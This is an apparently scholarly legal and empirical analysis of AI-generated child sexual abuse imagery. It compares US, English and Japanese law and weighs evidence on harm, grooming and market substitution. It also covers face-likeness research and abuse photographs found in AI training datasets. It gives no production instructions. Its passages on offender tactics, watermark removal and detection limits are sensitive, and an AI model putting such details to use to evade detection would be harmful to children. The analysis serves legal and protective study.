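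The commission concluded in 2012 that viewing CSAM does not "cause" people to commit sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. But the same chapter describes research suggesting that images may be the deciding factor for someone who already has those risk factors, chiefly deviant sexual beliefs and antisocial traits. The Seventh Circuit quoted the chapter's statement that frequent pornography use did not appear to predict reoffending among low-risk offenders. It left out the next sentence, which reports that frequent use and violent or child-related content were associated with more reoffending among high-risk offenders. The court's footnote therefore makes the research look a little more reassuring than it is. However, the high-risk finding is also only a correlation, and the most dangerous men may simply seek out the most extreme material.

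Some researchers think generators will make matters worse. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that a user can now order scenes to suit his fantasies, including more violent ones than he could find elsewhere, and can tell himself that nobody is harmed. They cite a 2022 study by Insoll and colleagues in which CSAM users who viewed more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. They also cite forum users who described sharing generated images as a "gateway" to real ones. The forum posts are worrying evidence of what some offenders want, but they do not measure how the images affect people. The 2022 study has the same problem of cause and effect as the older studies. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the evidence of a direct link between harm-minimising beliefs and offending as "scant".

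This evidence does not establish the connection that the U.S. Supreme Court required. It is enough for a legislature to act under the Canadian standard, which requires only a reasoned apprehension of harm, particularly where the evidence concerns people already at high risk.

### Whether the images could prevent abuse

The opposite theory is that a man who would otherwise abuse a child, or look at photographs of real abuse, might use images of children who do not exist instead. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point to population-level research, such as a 2011 study by Diamond and colleagues, in which wider access to pornography, including CSAM, coincided with lower rates of sexual offending. Other changes in a country over the same period, such as in policing or reporting habits, could also explain the lower rates.

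Some offenders have told researchers that images kept them from abusing children. The 2012 commission report quotes two, but both had already committed contact offences, so it is hard to judge how the images affected them later. The commission thought a cathartic effect unlikely for the vast majority of offenders, relying partly on researchers who said the theory had failed extensive tests in other areas of media research. In 2021, the commission summarised that report more firmly, writing that research had shown viewing "did not reduce the likelihood" of other sex offending against children. The evidence seems to justify only the more cautious 2012 wording.

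Much of the argument for a protective effect is philosophical. Moen and Sterri (2018) suggested that fictional or computer-generated material might give some people an outlet that harms nobody. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that harm reduction normally involves measured doses under supervision, whereas people use generators alone and without limit. They leave open whether carefully controlled material, which would not depict real children or be built from images of them, could help certain individuals. The case that synthetic images prevent abuse is even weaker than the case that they cause it. It rests on correlations between whole populations, a few offenders' accounts of themselves, and an argument from principle.

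### Grooming

There is no serious doubt that abusers show sexual images to children. The Anderegg opinion cites appeals court decisions from 2001 and 2011 as support, and the 2012 commission report describes offenders who used CSAM to groom a child or as a "blueprint" for the abuse. In the 2021 report, 93 of the 1,340 offenders (6.9%) had sent pornography to a minor, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. That category includes adult pornography and sexual pictures of the offender himself, and some recipients were police officers posing as children.

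The breadth of that category is a problem for the government's argument, because an offender who cannot get one kind of picture can use another. But only a picture of a child can suggest that other children enjoy such acts, and Congress found in 1996 that the grooming danger was "the same" whether that child was real or computer-generated. That finding was a prediction, but a sensible one, because a picture that a child believes is a photograph should affect her in the same way whatever its origin.

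Evidence about fully synthetic images is mostly anecdotal. Anderegg's case is an example, if the government's allegations are true, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite warnings from child-protection organisations. The numbers they give are about fabricated images of real children. In 11% of financial sexual extortion reports where analysts could identify the tactics, the offender threatened a child with fabricated sexual images of that child. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) describes Report Remove, a British helpline that lets young people report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the helpline received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise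 in the UK* (2026). These are also morphed images of real children rather than fully synthetic ones, and some may not have been made with AI.

Grooming has the clearest mechanism of the four routes. But no one has measured how often offenders use fully synthetic images for this, or whether children would be safer if those images were unavailable and offenders had to use something else.

### Whether synthetic images replace real ones

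The Court answered the market argument in 2002 by predicting that computer-made images, if good enough, would drive out real ones. Generators now come close to providing that substitute, so the prediction can be compared with data.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes the most detailed counts, but its figures use different units. In its statistics on AI material, a "report" is a webpage on which analysts have confirmed at least one illegal image or video, so each page counts once no matter how many it contains. The image figures count every picture or video separately. The IWF also warns in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that its counts do not necessarily represent unique individuals, because some creators generate many pictures of the same child.

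The January-to-October figures below are from the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The full-year figures for reports are from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), those for images and videos together are from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and those for videos alone are from *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) by YJLC, a British youth-justice legal centre. The two approximate numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

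| AI-generated material confirmed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, January to October | 199 | 426 | +114% |
| Images and videos, January to October | 6,459 | 5,560 | −14% |
| Reports with realistic material, full year | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Realistic images and videos, full year | about 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Realistic videos only, full year | about 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |

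As of November 2025, reports had more than doubled but the number of images had fallen, so the figures could be used either to alarm readers or to reassure them. By the end of the year the image count was up, although the full-year figures cover only realistic material and may not be exactly comparable. A few large collections found in one month can change the total substantially. The increase in videos is real, and 3,443 is a serious number, but the enormous percentage increase mainly reflects a starting point of about thirteen. It is better evidence of how poor video generators were in 2024 than of how much abuse material is in circulation.

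Testing the Court's prediction requires comparing AI material with real material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds. If the 491 reports of realistic AI material are counted on a similar basis, they make up about 0.16% of the total. Real images had not disappeared from the places the foundation searches.

This does not prove the Court wrong. Old photographs keep circulating, so the total would stay high even if abusers stopped making new ones. The count also misses images that people generate at home and never post, which are the ones most likely to satisfy a viewer who would otherwise have looked online. And nobody knows how many real images there would have been without generators, so it is impossible to tell whether synthetic images have replaced any.

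A better objection to the Court's reasoning is that the Court assumed producers sell their images. The 2012 commission report found that none of the federal offenders prosecuted for distribution in fiscal year 2010 had distributed images by running a commercial website. People mostly shared files for free or bartered them, and some began making images of abuse to gain access to other people's collections. A man who abuses a child because he wants to, and photographs it, will not stop because a computer can make a similar picture. Where images are bartered, synthetic ones could reduce or increase harm to children. They might give a collector something to trade without abusing a child, or they might get him into a group that swaps photographs of real abuse.

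The content of the AI videos is equally ambiguous evidence. In 2025, 65% of them were in Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*). Perhaps people use generators for scenes that are hard to find, which would fit the Court's theory. Or perhaps the tools encourage users to ask for worse things, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues fear. The figures fit both explanations, so they don't give either side of the market argument much support.

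### Telling generated images from photographs

The government has two complaints about enforcement. The first is that defendants may pass off photographs of real abuse as computer-made, which a ban on synthetic images would address directly. The second is that police may search for children who do not exist. A ban would help with this only if it reduced the number of images, because officers who find a realistic picture must still work out whether a child is in danger, even if possessing it is a crime either way.

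Both complaints depend on how well people and software can tell generated images from photographs. The Japan Times (2025) reports the IWF's finding that most of the AI material it identified in the first half of 2025 was realistic enough for UK law to treat it as actual footage. That finding is about appearance, as is the English test. The analysts had already identified the material as AI-generated, so they could evidently sometimes tell. The count does not include generated images they took for photographs, or show how many photographs they took for generated images. The second mistake is more dangerous because it could leave a real child without help.

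Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that checking whether an image is real takes time investigators could spend on children at risk, and that editing can remove background details that would help police locate a victim. They add that technology companies do not always label AI material when they report it, partly for fear of mislabelling a picture of a real child. They do not estimate how many hours investigators lose this way. Judge Lee's concurrence in Anderegg also gives no estimate, and no error rate for examiners. It relies on testimony, a newspaper article and statements by campaigners. People who do this work can credibly say that the burden exists, but a court applying strict scrutiny would want to know how large it is.

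Technical tools help only partly. Some developers add watermarks, often invisible, to the images their models produce. Mai and colleagues describe research as mixed on whether fine-tuning can remove these watermarks, and they list reliable attribution of an image to a model as an open problem. A watermark can show that a picture came from a generator, but a missing watermark doesn't show that the picture is real, because many models never add one. Even a perfect detector would not settle the legal question, since a generated picture may still show a real child.

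### Studies that could settle these points

A randomised trial would be the clearest test of whether synthetic images change behaviour, but no ethics committee could approve giving participants the images, and doing so would be a crime in most countries. Mai and colleagues note that the material's criminal status makes randomised trials difficult even for the narrower question of how much a tool helps people produce it.

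The best realistic alternative is to follow a large group of men over time. *Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children* shows that researchers can ask about this subject on a large scale, using samples matched to the census in Australia, the UK and the US. But existing questions are too broad. *A Descriptive Study of the Attitudes, Characteristics and Behaviours* asked men whether they had deliberately viewed pornographic material containing people under eighteen, without distinguishing photographs from generated images. A new survey could ask about each, then question the same men again over several years, with strong guarantees of anonymity. Researchers would compare men who had used only synthetic images with men who had similar sexual interests and criminal histories but had used no such images. A higher rate of later abuse among the first group would support the government's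 position, while a lower rate would support the theory that the images prevent abuse. Courts could also record whether an offender's images were synthetic, so that a future version of Baskurt's analysis could report the groups separately.

To study grooming, researchers could read the messages in a random sample of prosecutions and record whether the offender sent pictures, what kind, and whether the child then did what he asked. This would show how often offenders use synthetic pictures and whether those cases differ from the rest, but it would not prove that the pictures caused the outcome.

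To test the market argument, researchers would need to count newly made photographs of real abuse rather than everything in circulation. Investigators could estimate when each photograph was taken from file data or the age of an identified victim. The Court's prediction would be much more plausible if new photographs became rarer on forums that accept generated images but not on forums that ban them. The researchers would need to keep their search effort constant, because otherwise changes in the count could reflect changes in how much they searched.

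The enforcement question is the easiest to answer. Researchers could test examiners and detection software on a mix of real and synthetic images of known origin, compressed and resized as they would be in a real case, and report how often each type is mistaken for the other. The first round could use lawful pictures, and police could repeat the test on material seized in solved cases. Police forces could also log the hours they spend trying to identify each child and record which searches turned out to be for a child who did not exist.

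## When a generated image shows a real child

Even with a perfect detector of generated images, American courts would still have to decide whether a generated picture shows a real child, and so whether to treat it as morphed or fully synthetic. This is hard because the person people recognise in a picture may not be anyone whose photograph was used to make it. A model may learn from thousands of photographs of children and produce a face that resembles none of them. It may also produce a face that a girl's classmates recognise, although the user has never heard of her. A legal test could depend on how someone made the image or on whom people see in it, and the federal definition of an identifiable minor uses both.

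### The definition of an identifiable minor

The federal morphing provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2256(8)(C), applies only if the image appears to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct. Section 2256(9) defines an identifiable minor as a person who was a minor when someone "created, adapted, or modified" the image, or "whose image as a minor was used" to make or alter it. The person must also be "recognizable as an actual person" by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark.

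The two ways of meeting the age condition have different consequences for generators. If the girl was under eighteen when someone made the image, she only has to be recognisable, and the definition does not require that anyone used her picture. An image generated from text could therefore qualify even if the prosecutor cannot trace it to a photograph. If she was already an adult, the prosecutor must show that someone used a childhood picture of her to make the image.

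It is simple to show that a child's picture was "used in creating" an edited photograph, but for a generator it depends on what the phrase means. Every training photograph has some influence on a model's parameters, so on the broadest reading every later image "uses" all of them. A narrower reading would require that the user, or someone who adapted the model, chose the child's picture. The statute does not settle which reading applies. Even on the broadest reading, the recognition condition would still exclude nearly everyone in the training set.

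The phrase "recognizable as an actual person" is better read as requiring a child who exists, not just a photorealistic face, because Congress dealt with realistic images separately in paragraph (8)(B). However, the definition does not "require proof of the actual identity" of the child, so a prosecutor does not need her name. If police find an altered picture next to the holiday photograph it came from, they can show that it depicts a real girl without learning who she is. If they find only the finished picture and nobody recognises her, this rule helps them much less, because they have no evidence that she exists.

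The definition also leaves open who must be able to recognise the child, whereas the definition of "indistinguishable" refers to "an ordinary person viewing the depiction". Most children are recognisable only to people who know them, so a test based on recognition by strangers would exclude victims like the granddaughters in Mecham. Courts therefore have good reason to accept recognition by relatives or classmates, or a comparison with a known photograph.

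It is also unclear whether the provision covers accidental likenesses. It applies to an image created "to appear that" an identifiable minor is engaging in the conduct, which could describe either the maker's purpose or how the image looks. The federal offences also require a defendant to act knowingly, so someone whose generator happened to reproduce a real child's face could argue that he did not know the child existed.

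### Research on generated faces

According to Mai and colleagues, existing guidance does not specify how closely an image must resemble a person, which features count, or whether software must reach the same decision as a human investigator. They are discussing intimate images of adults, which are unlawful only if the person is real and identifiable, but the morphing provision leaves the same questions unanswered.

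Generators rarely reproduce a whole training image. Mai and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found only 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most-duplicated training examples, or about 0.03%. But a generated image can show a recognisable person without copying any photograph, if the model has learned her face and shows it from a new angle.

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) looked for such cases in six collections of synthetic faces, which researchers produce to train face recognition software without photographs of real people. They compared the synthetic faces with the photographs that had trained the generators. Recognition software converted each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scored how close any two lists were. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel then inspected the 1,500 closest pairs from each collection.

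They found convincing matches in all six collections. Some synthetic faces were slight variations on a training photograph, while others seemed to show the same person in a different pose or light. The makers of one collection had already removed faces that scored as too similar to the training data, but real identities remained.

The scores alone would have greatly exaggerated the problem. The researchers used a threshold at which the software wrongly matches two different people in 0.01% of comparisons on a standard test. Almost every synthetic face matched a training photograph with a score above that threshold. But some high-scoring pairs included a picture with no face in it, and others showed faces that human observers did not think looked like the same person. The researchers published as examples only pairs that several observers all agreed looked like the same person.

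The number of comparisons explains part of this. A false match rate of one in 10,000 is strict for a single comparison, but software that compares one synthetic face with photographs of 100,000 different people should produce about ten false matches, even if the face copies nobody.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also disregarded matches between children's faces. Face recognition software makes many errors with children, and people find it hard to judge whether two pictures show the same child. Their study is good evidence that generators can reproduce real faces, but it does not show how often they reproduce the faces of real children.

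*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) is more reassuring about the typical synthetic face. It found that the real face closest to a synthetic one most often scored below 0.4 for similarity, and took this to mean that the synthetic faces were properly separate from real ones. Both findings can be true, since a collection can consist mostly of new faces and still contain some copies. A criminal court would be concerned with one image, so a finding about typical faces would not help it much.

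In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to trace face recognition models trained on synthetic faces back to their source data. They identified the synthetic dataset every time, and the real dataset used to train its generator in 54.5% of cases. This could help an investigator find where a model's training data came from, but it does not identify anyone in that data.

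Software can also miss a likeness that people see. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *If I Change Your Eyes, Are You Still You?*, asked 102 participants to judge 162 manipulated faces. The eyes were the most important cue, and people began to see the target person when her eyes appeared with one other feature of hers. The gap between people and software was widest at that point, because people recognised the victim and the models did not. Mai and colleagues note that the researchers made these faces without deep learning, so the result may not hold for images from current generators.

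Prosecutors could also rely on features other than the face, and the federal definition mentions birthmarks. Forensic researchers have studied how to identify people by skin marks, tattoos, and vein and knuckle patterns, but Mai and colleagues are unsure whether anyone has tested such features in synthetic images. An edited photograph may preserve a real birthmark, whereas a generator could invent one.

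### Why no similarity score decides the legal question

The federal definition requires that a person be recognisable but sets no minimum similarity score. A court would have trouble setting one, because a score of 0.4 may represent different degrees of likeness in different programs. The right threshold also depends on its purpose. A phone's owner can try again after a false rejection, but a false match in a criminal case could help to convict an innocent person.

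Even a high score is not the probability that two pictures show the same child, which also depends on how many faces the examiner searched and on the other evidence. A match with the only child whose photographs were on the defendant's laptop is much more persuasive than the best match from a search of a million strangers. An expert might reasonably tell a jury about a score as part of the evidence, along with file histories and testimony from people who know the child, but the jury would still have to decide whether the child is recognisable.

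### The Japanese test

Japanese courts use no numerical threshold to decide whether a computer-made picture still shows the child in the photograph it was based on. In the case of the graphic designer who worked from old photography books, the Tokyo High Court (2017) approved a test based on whether an ordinary person, using common sense, would recognise the child in the picture as the real child. The picture need not copy the child's pose, and the method used to make it does not matter, so even a faithful drawing by hand could qualify.

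For each picture, prosecutors had to prove that the girl existed, that she was under eighteen in the photograph, and that the picture showed her. Of the 34 pictures, seven failed because the photographs a medical expert had judged to show a child did not match those the designer had used. Another six failed because police had only image files, which someone might have altered, and could not find the original books. Of the remaining 21, only four had strong enough evidence of age. One of these differed too much from its photograph, which left three.

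So only one picture failed because of a poor likeness, while thirty failed because of the evidence about the source photograph or the girl's age. An image generated from text usually has no source photograph.

The judges also disagreed about the wrong done to girls who had since grown up. The Tokyo High Court saw no concrete violation of their rights some twenty-five years later, and thought the pictures were wrong only because they encouraged people to see children as sexual objects. It replaced a suspended prison sentence and fine with a fine alone. Justice Yamaguchi of the Supreme Court of Japan later wrote in a concurring opinion that a child's interest in not becoming a target of sexual exploitation deserves the same protection after she turns eighteen.

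The Supreme Court was interpreting the law as it stood before a 2014 amendment. But the current definition still requires a visible depiction of a child, so the child very probably still has to be real. *日本法の児童ポルノの児童性・実在性の立証*, by the defence lawyer Okumura (2025), reproduces the definition.

### Four cases

The table applies to a realistic image whose sexual content meets each country's threshold. "Possession" means keeping the image without showing it to anyone.

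| How someone made the image | Law | Main provision | Is possession punishable? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From text alone | US federal | § 1466A if obscene; § 2256(8)(C) if a real child is recognisable | Not at home in the Seventh Circuit, if the image depicts no real child | Whether an accidental likeness counts |
| From text alone | England and Wales | Protection of Children Act 1978, s. 1; Criminal Justice Act 1988, s. 160 | Yes | Little |
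| From text alone | Japan | None in the CSAM law, unless the image depicts a real child | No, unless it depicts a real child | How to connect the face to one child |
| By altering a clothed photograph of a real child | US federal | § 2256(8)(C) | Yes, under the statute | Whether Stanley protects possession at home; whether nudity alone is enough |
| By altering a clothed photograph of a real child | England and Wales | As above | Yes | Little |
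| By altering a clothed photograph of a real child | Japan | Child pornography law, arts. 2 and 7 | Yes, if for sexual purposes | Whether higher courts will follow the first conviction |
| With a model fine-tuned on one child's ordinary photographs | US federal | § 2256(8)(C) if she is recognisable | Yes, under the statute | Whether Stanley applies; whether training counts as "use" if she was already an adult |
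| With a model fine-tuned on one child's ordinary photographs | England and Wales | As above | Yes | Little |
| With a model fine-tuned on one child's ordinary photographs | Japan | Arts. 2 and 7, if an ordinary person would recognise her | Probably, if for sexual purposes | Whether training photographs can prove whom the image shows |
| By blending several real children's faces | US federal | § 2256(8)(C) if at least one child is recognisable; otherwise § 1466A if obscene | Depends on whether a child is recognisable | Who must recognise the child |
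| By blending several real children's faces | England and Wales | As above | Yes | Little |
| By blending several real children's faces | Japan | Arts. 2 and 7, only if the image still depicts a particular child | Probably not | How much of one child's likeness must remain |

The answers under English law barely change, because a realistic image that gives the impression of a child is a pseudo-photograph whoever's face it shows. Possession is an offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988, which The National Archives' *Regina v Hashim Hussain* cites alongside the 1978 Act. English courts have long treated composites this way. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* describes R v Jaycock (2024), in which a man was sentenced for pseudo-photographs after superimposing children's faces on images of adults.

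Less realistic composites used to be harder to prosecute. Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph* describes Goodland v DPP, in which a man had taped together parts of two photographs. The result was not a pseudo-photograph because it did not "appear to be a photograph". The *Protection of Children Act 1978* was later extended to images derived from photographs, including "a combination" of them. It would probably now cover the taped pictures, as well as a blend of several children's faces that does not look photographic.

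An image made from text alone is the hardest case in American law. Because of the government's concession in Anderegg, the court did not have to decide the question of likeness, but in another case prosecutors might search a model's training data and find a photograph that resembles the face. Resemblance alone would be weak evidence, because such a search can produce many chance matches and the software is unreliable with children. The case would be much stronger if the user had typed the name of a child actor whose face the model had learned. The likeness would then be deliberate, and the word "created" in the morphing provision fits that conduct well.

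When someone alters a photograph of a clothed child, proving that the child is real may be easy, but under US federal law the image must also depict "sexually explicit conduct". The definition includes a "lascivious exhibition" of certain parts of the body, but not nudity alone. A jury could therefore find that a picture in which software has removed a child's clothes falls outside the morphing provision. English law requires only that the image be indecent, and Japan's covers nudity that "arouses or stimulates sexual desire". The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 partly fills the American gap by punishing people who distribute intimate images of identifiable children without consent, but Mai and colleagues note that it does not cover creation or possession.

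According to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn*, the Nagoya District Court sentenced a former primary-school teacher in June 2026 to three and a half years in prison for possessing AI-edited images, among other acts. The judge found that the images came from an AI editing website and were based on photographs of students. Investigators could therefore connect the pictures to real children, whereas most of the charges against the graphic designer had failed at that step.

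When someone fine-tunes a model on one child's photographs, those photographs will often be the strongest evidence, if police find them. Otherwise, an examiner may have to work from the model. Mai and colleagues cite research that partly reconstructed a person's training images from an add-on file alone. They also report that tests for whether a model learned from a particular picture work better on small, narrowly trained add-ons than on large models, but the examiner has to know which picture or person to look for. If a defendant only downloaded the finished image and never had the model, the prosecutor may have to rely solely on someone recognising the child.

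If she was already an adult when the image was made, this case also supports a moderately broad reading of "used in creating". Someone chose her childhood photographs to reproduce her likeness, which is much closer to ordinary morphing than to the incidental use of one photograph among millions. The Tokyo High Court was indifferent to the maker's method, which supports a similar reading in Japan, although its case involved pictures traced from individual photographs.

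Blending several children's faces does not necessarily make them anonymous. In Zhao and Bülthoff's *How Much Face Identity Information Is Required for Face Recognition?*, 31 people viewed equal blends of three colleagues' faces and correctly named an average of 1.5 of the three, compared with 0.45 expected from guessing. In later experiments, participants did better than chance even when a face made up only 12.5% of the blend. People who knew the faces did better than those who did not.

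These results probably overstate how often someone would recognise a child in a blended image. The faces were all adult, and in the naming test participants chose from a list of twenty colleagues. Scoring above chance is also far from recognising faces reliably. But the study suggests that a classmate may recognise a child in a blend that a juror would not, which makes it more important that the federal definition doesn't specify who must recognise the child.

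If nobody can recognise any of the children, the morphing provision does not apply, even though the maker used pictures of all of them. A prosecutor could instead charge the image as "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor, and the defendant might then argue that he produced it without using "any actual minor". Those words are ambiguous here because he did use photographs of actual minors. But Congress barred this defence in morphing cases, which suggests it thought that people who only altered children's photographs might otherwise succeed with it. Obscenity under section 1466A is therefore the safer charge, though it raises the same doubt about possession at home as it does for an image generated from text.

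## Whether abuse images in the training data change the status of the output

American law usually treats a generated picture as made without children if no real child is recognisable in it. But the model that produced it may have been trained on photographs of real abuse. In her 2024 paper, Pfefferkorn calls pictures from such models "abuse-trained". She thinks Congress can probably ban them under Ferber, even if they are not obscene and show no identifiable child.

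The morphing provision already covers images in which a real child is recognisable, and section 1466A already punishes people who make or distribute obscene images. The argument that abuse photographs in the training data make a generated picture CSAM would therefore change the result only for pictures that are neither obscene nor of a recognisable real child, and for obscene pictures that a person keeps at home, which the Seventh Circuit protected in Anderegg. If the argument succeeded, Osborne would apply to these pictures instead of Stanley, and the government could punish someone for keeping them.

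### Use, injury and demand

Paragraph (A) of the federal definition covers a sexually explicit picture if its production "involves the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". Pfefferkorn reads this as covering images from a model trained on abuse imagery, because the training data included photographs of such a minor. The wording makes this reading difficult, since using a photograph of a child is not obviously the same as using the child. Congress seems to have recognised the difference, because its definition of an identifiable minor refers to a person "whose image as a minor was used".

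The broad reading also covers too much. Paragraph (A) does not require the finished picture to show a child, so a generated picture of two adults having sex would be CSAM if the model had been trained on a single abuse photograph. Pfefferkorn herself calls this problem a "new conundrum".

Another version of the argument depends on injury to the children in the photographs. The Court in Ferber treated each circulation of an abuse image as a new harm to the child. Pfefferkorn argues that people who generate pictures with models trained on abuse images rely on training sets whose continued circulation causes that harm, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues also say that training on CSAM revictimises real children. This argument is persuasive about the training set, because everyone who downloads the photographs copies them, but less so about the output. Someone who uses the finished model does not need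 the photographs, and a person who looks at a picture of an imaginary child does not see the victim. A survivor may still be distressed to learn that a model was trained on images of her abuse, but the courts that accept distress as a reason to ban morphed images have done so where the child was recognisable.

The argument about demand comes from Osborne, which allowed states to punish possession to shrink the market for abuse images. In his concurrence in Anderegg (text at Law.co), Judge Lee wrote that the market for generated pictures "may impact the demand for actual CSAM", since developers could use real material for training. He added that the record was "insufficient to evaluate these complex issues".

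Whether training creates demand depends on who collects the images and why. A company that scrapes billions of pictures from the web isn't looking for abuse photographs and pays nobody to make them. The demand argument is stronger against someone who deliberately fine-tunes a model on abuse photographs, and Pfefferkorn cites some evidence that offenders have retrained models on photographs of existing victims. But they can do that with photographs that already circulate. Her own version of the argument is conditional on evidence that people trade abuse photographs for training, and neither she nor Lee cites any.

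Lee quoted Sobel's *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026) for the fact that a major training dataset contained abuse images. Sobel's main argument, however, makes it harder to treat abuse-trained output like real abuse imagery. He distinguishes photographs, which record events, from deepfakes, which only depict them, and warns that a reason for regulating records may not justify regulating depictions. He also criticises courts for treating fictional depictions as factual records when someone challenges a ban on them. A generated picture of an imaginary child depicts something that never happened, whatever the model was trained on. If the training data matters, it must be because of how the training affected the children in the abuse images.

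### The LAION-5B study

Lee almost certainly meant LAION-5B, a dataset that the nonprofit LAION published for anyone to use. It contains more than five billion links to images on the open web, according to a 404 Media report in the AI Incident Database. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, the model that Anderegg allegedly used.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset in four ways. He used PhotoDNA, a perceptual hashing tool that can match an image even after small changes, and cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file. Both depend on lists of known abuse images. To find abuse images that were not on any list, he could use the other two methods, which were searching for images that closely resembled others and running classifiers, programs trained to recognise a type of content.

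Thiel found "many hundreds" of known abuse images and new candidates that outside organisations verified. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) gives the total as more than 1,000. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the images came from many sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. The researchers did not view the abuse images. They reported the links to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which confirmed matches where possible.

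A thousand images among five billion is one in five million. This proportion is a minimum, because methods that rely on hash lists find only images that someone has already identified.

LAION withdrew the dataset after the study and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It could not recall copies people had already made. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it".

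Anderegg's case might therefore have tested the argument about training data. Prosecutors would have had to show which version of Stable Diffusion he used and what its developers had trained it on. Instead, they conceded that nobody could link his images to an actual child.

### What AI companies have found since

The largest recent finds come from Amazon, which reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images to NCMEC in 2025, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon found the images by comparing data it had gathered for AI training with hashes of known images, and it removed them before training. About 99.97% of the reports came from "non-proprietary" training data, which a spokesperson said came from outside sources.

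Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025. Amazon said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material, but newspapers and politicians misread the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon's 380,000 reports are not a reliable count of real abuse photographs either, because the company deliberately accepted loose matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives".

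Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had also found possible CSAM in training data and reported it. Meta said it searches its data but did not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. An NCMEC official described the other companies' reports as "a handful".

Given these reports, any large, unscreened collection of web images probably contains some abuse photographs. A data scientist at Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, told Bloomberg that his organisation already knew this. But images that Amazon removed before training cannot have influenced its models. The reports are better evidence about older and future models trained on unscreened data.

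### From a dataset to a particular picture

Even if a training set contained abuse photographs, they may have had little effect on a particular picture. If only one in every five million training images were a known abuse image, a model would probably produce most of its pictures in much the same way without them. According to Axios, however, a small selection may be enough to help a model create many new abuse images. Both can be true because a few examples might improve a model's general ability to depict abuse without leaving a visible trace in any one picture.

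A model may also be able to depict abuse without having been trained on images of it. In a memo for state legislators, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff describe two routes. A model may learn from CSAM directly, or it may combine what it learned from adult pornography and from pictures of children. Some research on ordinary images supports the second route. Mai and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which models could combine abilities once they had reliably learned each one. They also cite tests in which image quality fell as requests included more concepts. None of this research used abuse material, so it does not show how well the second route works, but it does mean that a realistic picture of abuse does not prove that the model learned from abuse photographs.

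A court that accepted the argument would have to decide how close the connection must be. It could require only that the training set contained an abuse photograph, or that such photographs improved the model's ability to depict abuse, or that they contributed to the picture named in the charge. The last test is the fairest in a criminal case, because the prosecution has to prove that a particular picture is illegal. Pfefferkorn cites a federal judge who wrote that prosecutors could not use "the law of averages" to prove that an image showed a real child, and they should not be able to use the contents of a five-billion-image dataset that way either.

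Current research mostly helps with the loosest of these tests. Membership inference estimates whether a model learned from a specific image. According to Mai and colleagues, courts would need such methods to be highly reliable with very few false positives, and existing methods do not consistently achieve this, although they do better on small add-on files. Researchers have also begun to study whether a model learned from any picture of a given person. But prosecutors may need to show that the model learned the person's identity together with nude or sexual images, which Mai and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

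Even a perfect membership test would not show that a photograph influenced a particular output. The most direct way to find out would be to retrain the model without the photograph and compare the results. For a large model, this would be extremely expensive, and removing one image would rarely change the output visibly.

An image that a model has memorised is much easier to trace, because the output nearly copies a training photograph. If that photograph shows real abuse, the output reproduces a record of the abuse, so a prosecutor hardly needs a new theory about training. Near copies are rare and mostly involve images that are duplicated in the training data. Abuse photographs that have circulated for decades may be duplicated more often than most, although nobody seems to have measured this.

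Ordinary evidence is likely to be more useful than any of these methods. If police find a folder of abuse photographs next to the add-on file someone trained on them, they can show what the model learned from and that its maker knew. Pfefferkorn expects cases against people who trained a model themselves to be easier to prove than cases about images downloaded from the internet. People who download a popular base model usually don't know what is in its training data, and Pfefferkorn thinks any new law should protect those who neither knew nor had reason to know.

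### A survivor's lawsuit against xAI

On August 26, 2026, an abuse survivor using the name Jane Doe 1 sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in a federal court in San Jose. According to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026), NCMEC first identified her as a victim in the early 2000s, and people have been sharing pictures of the abuse online for almost twenty years. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on those images, that Grok has produced new ones of her, and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified the generated material.

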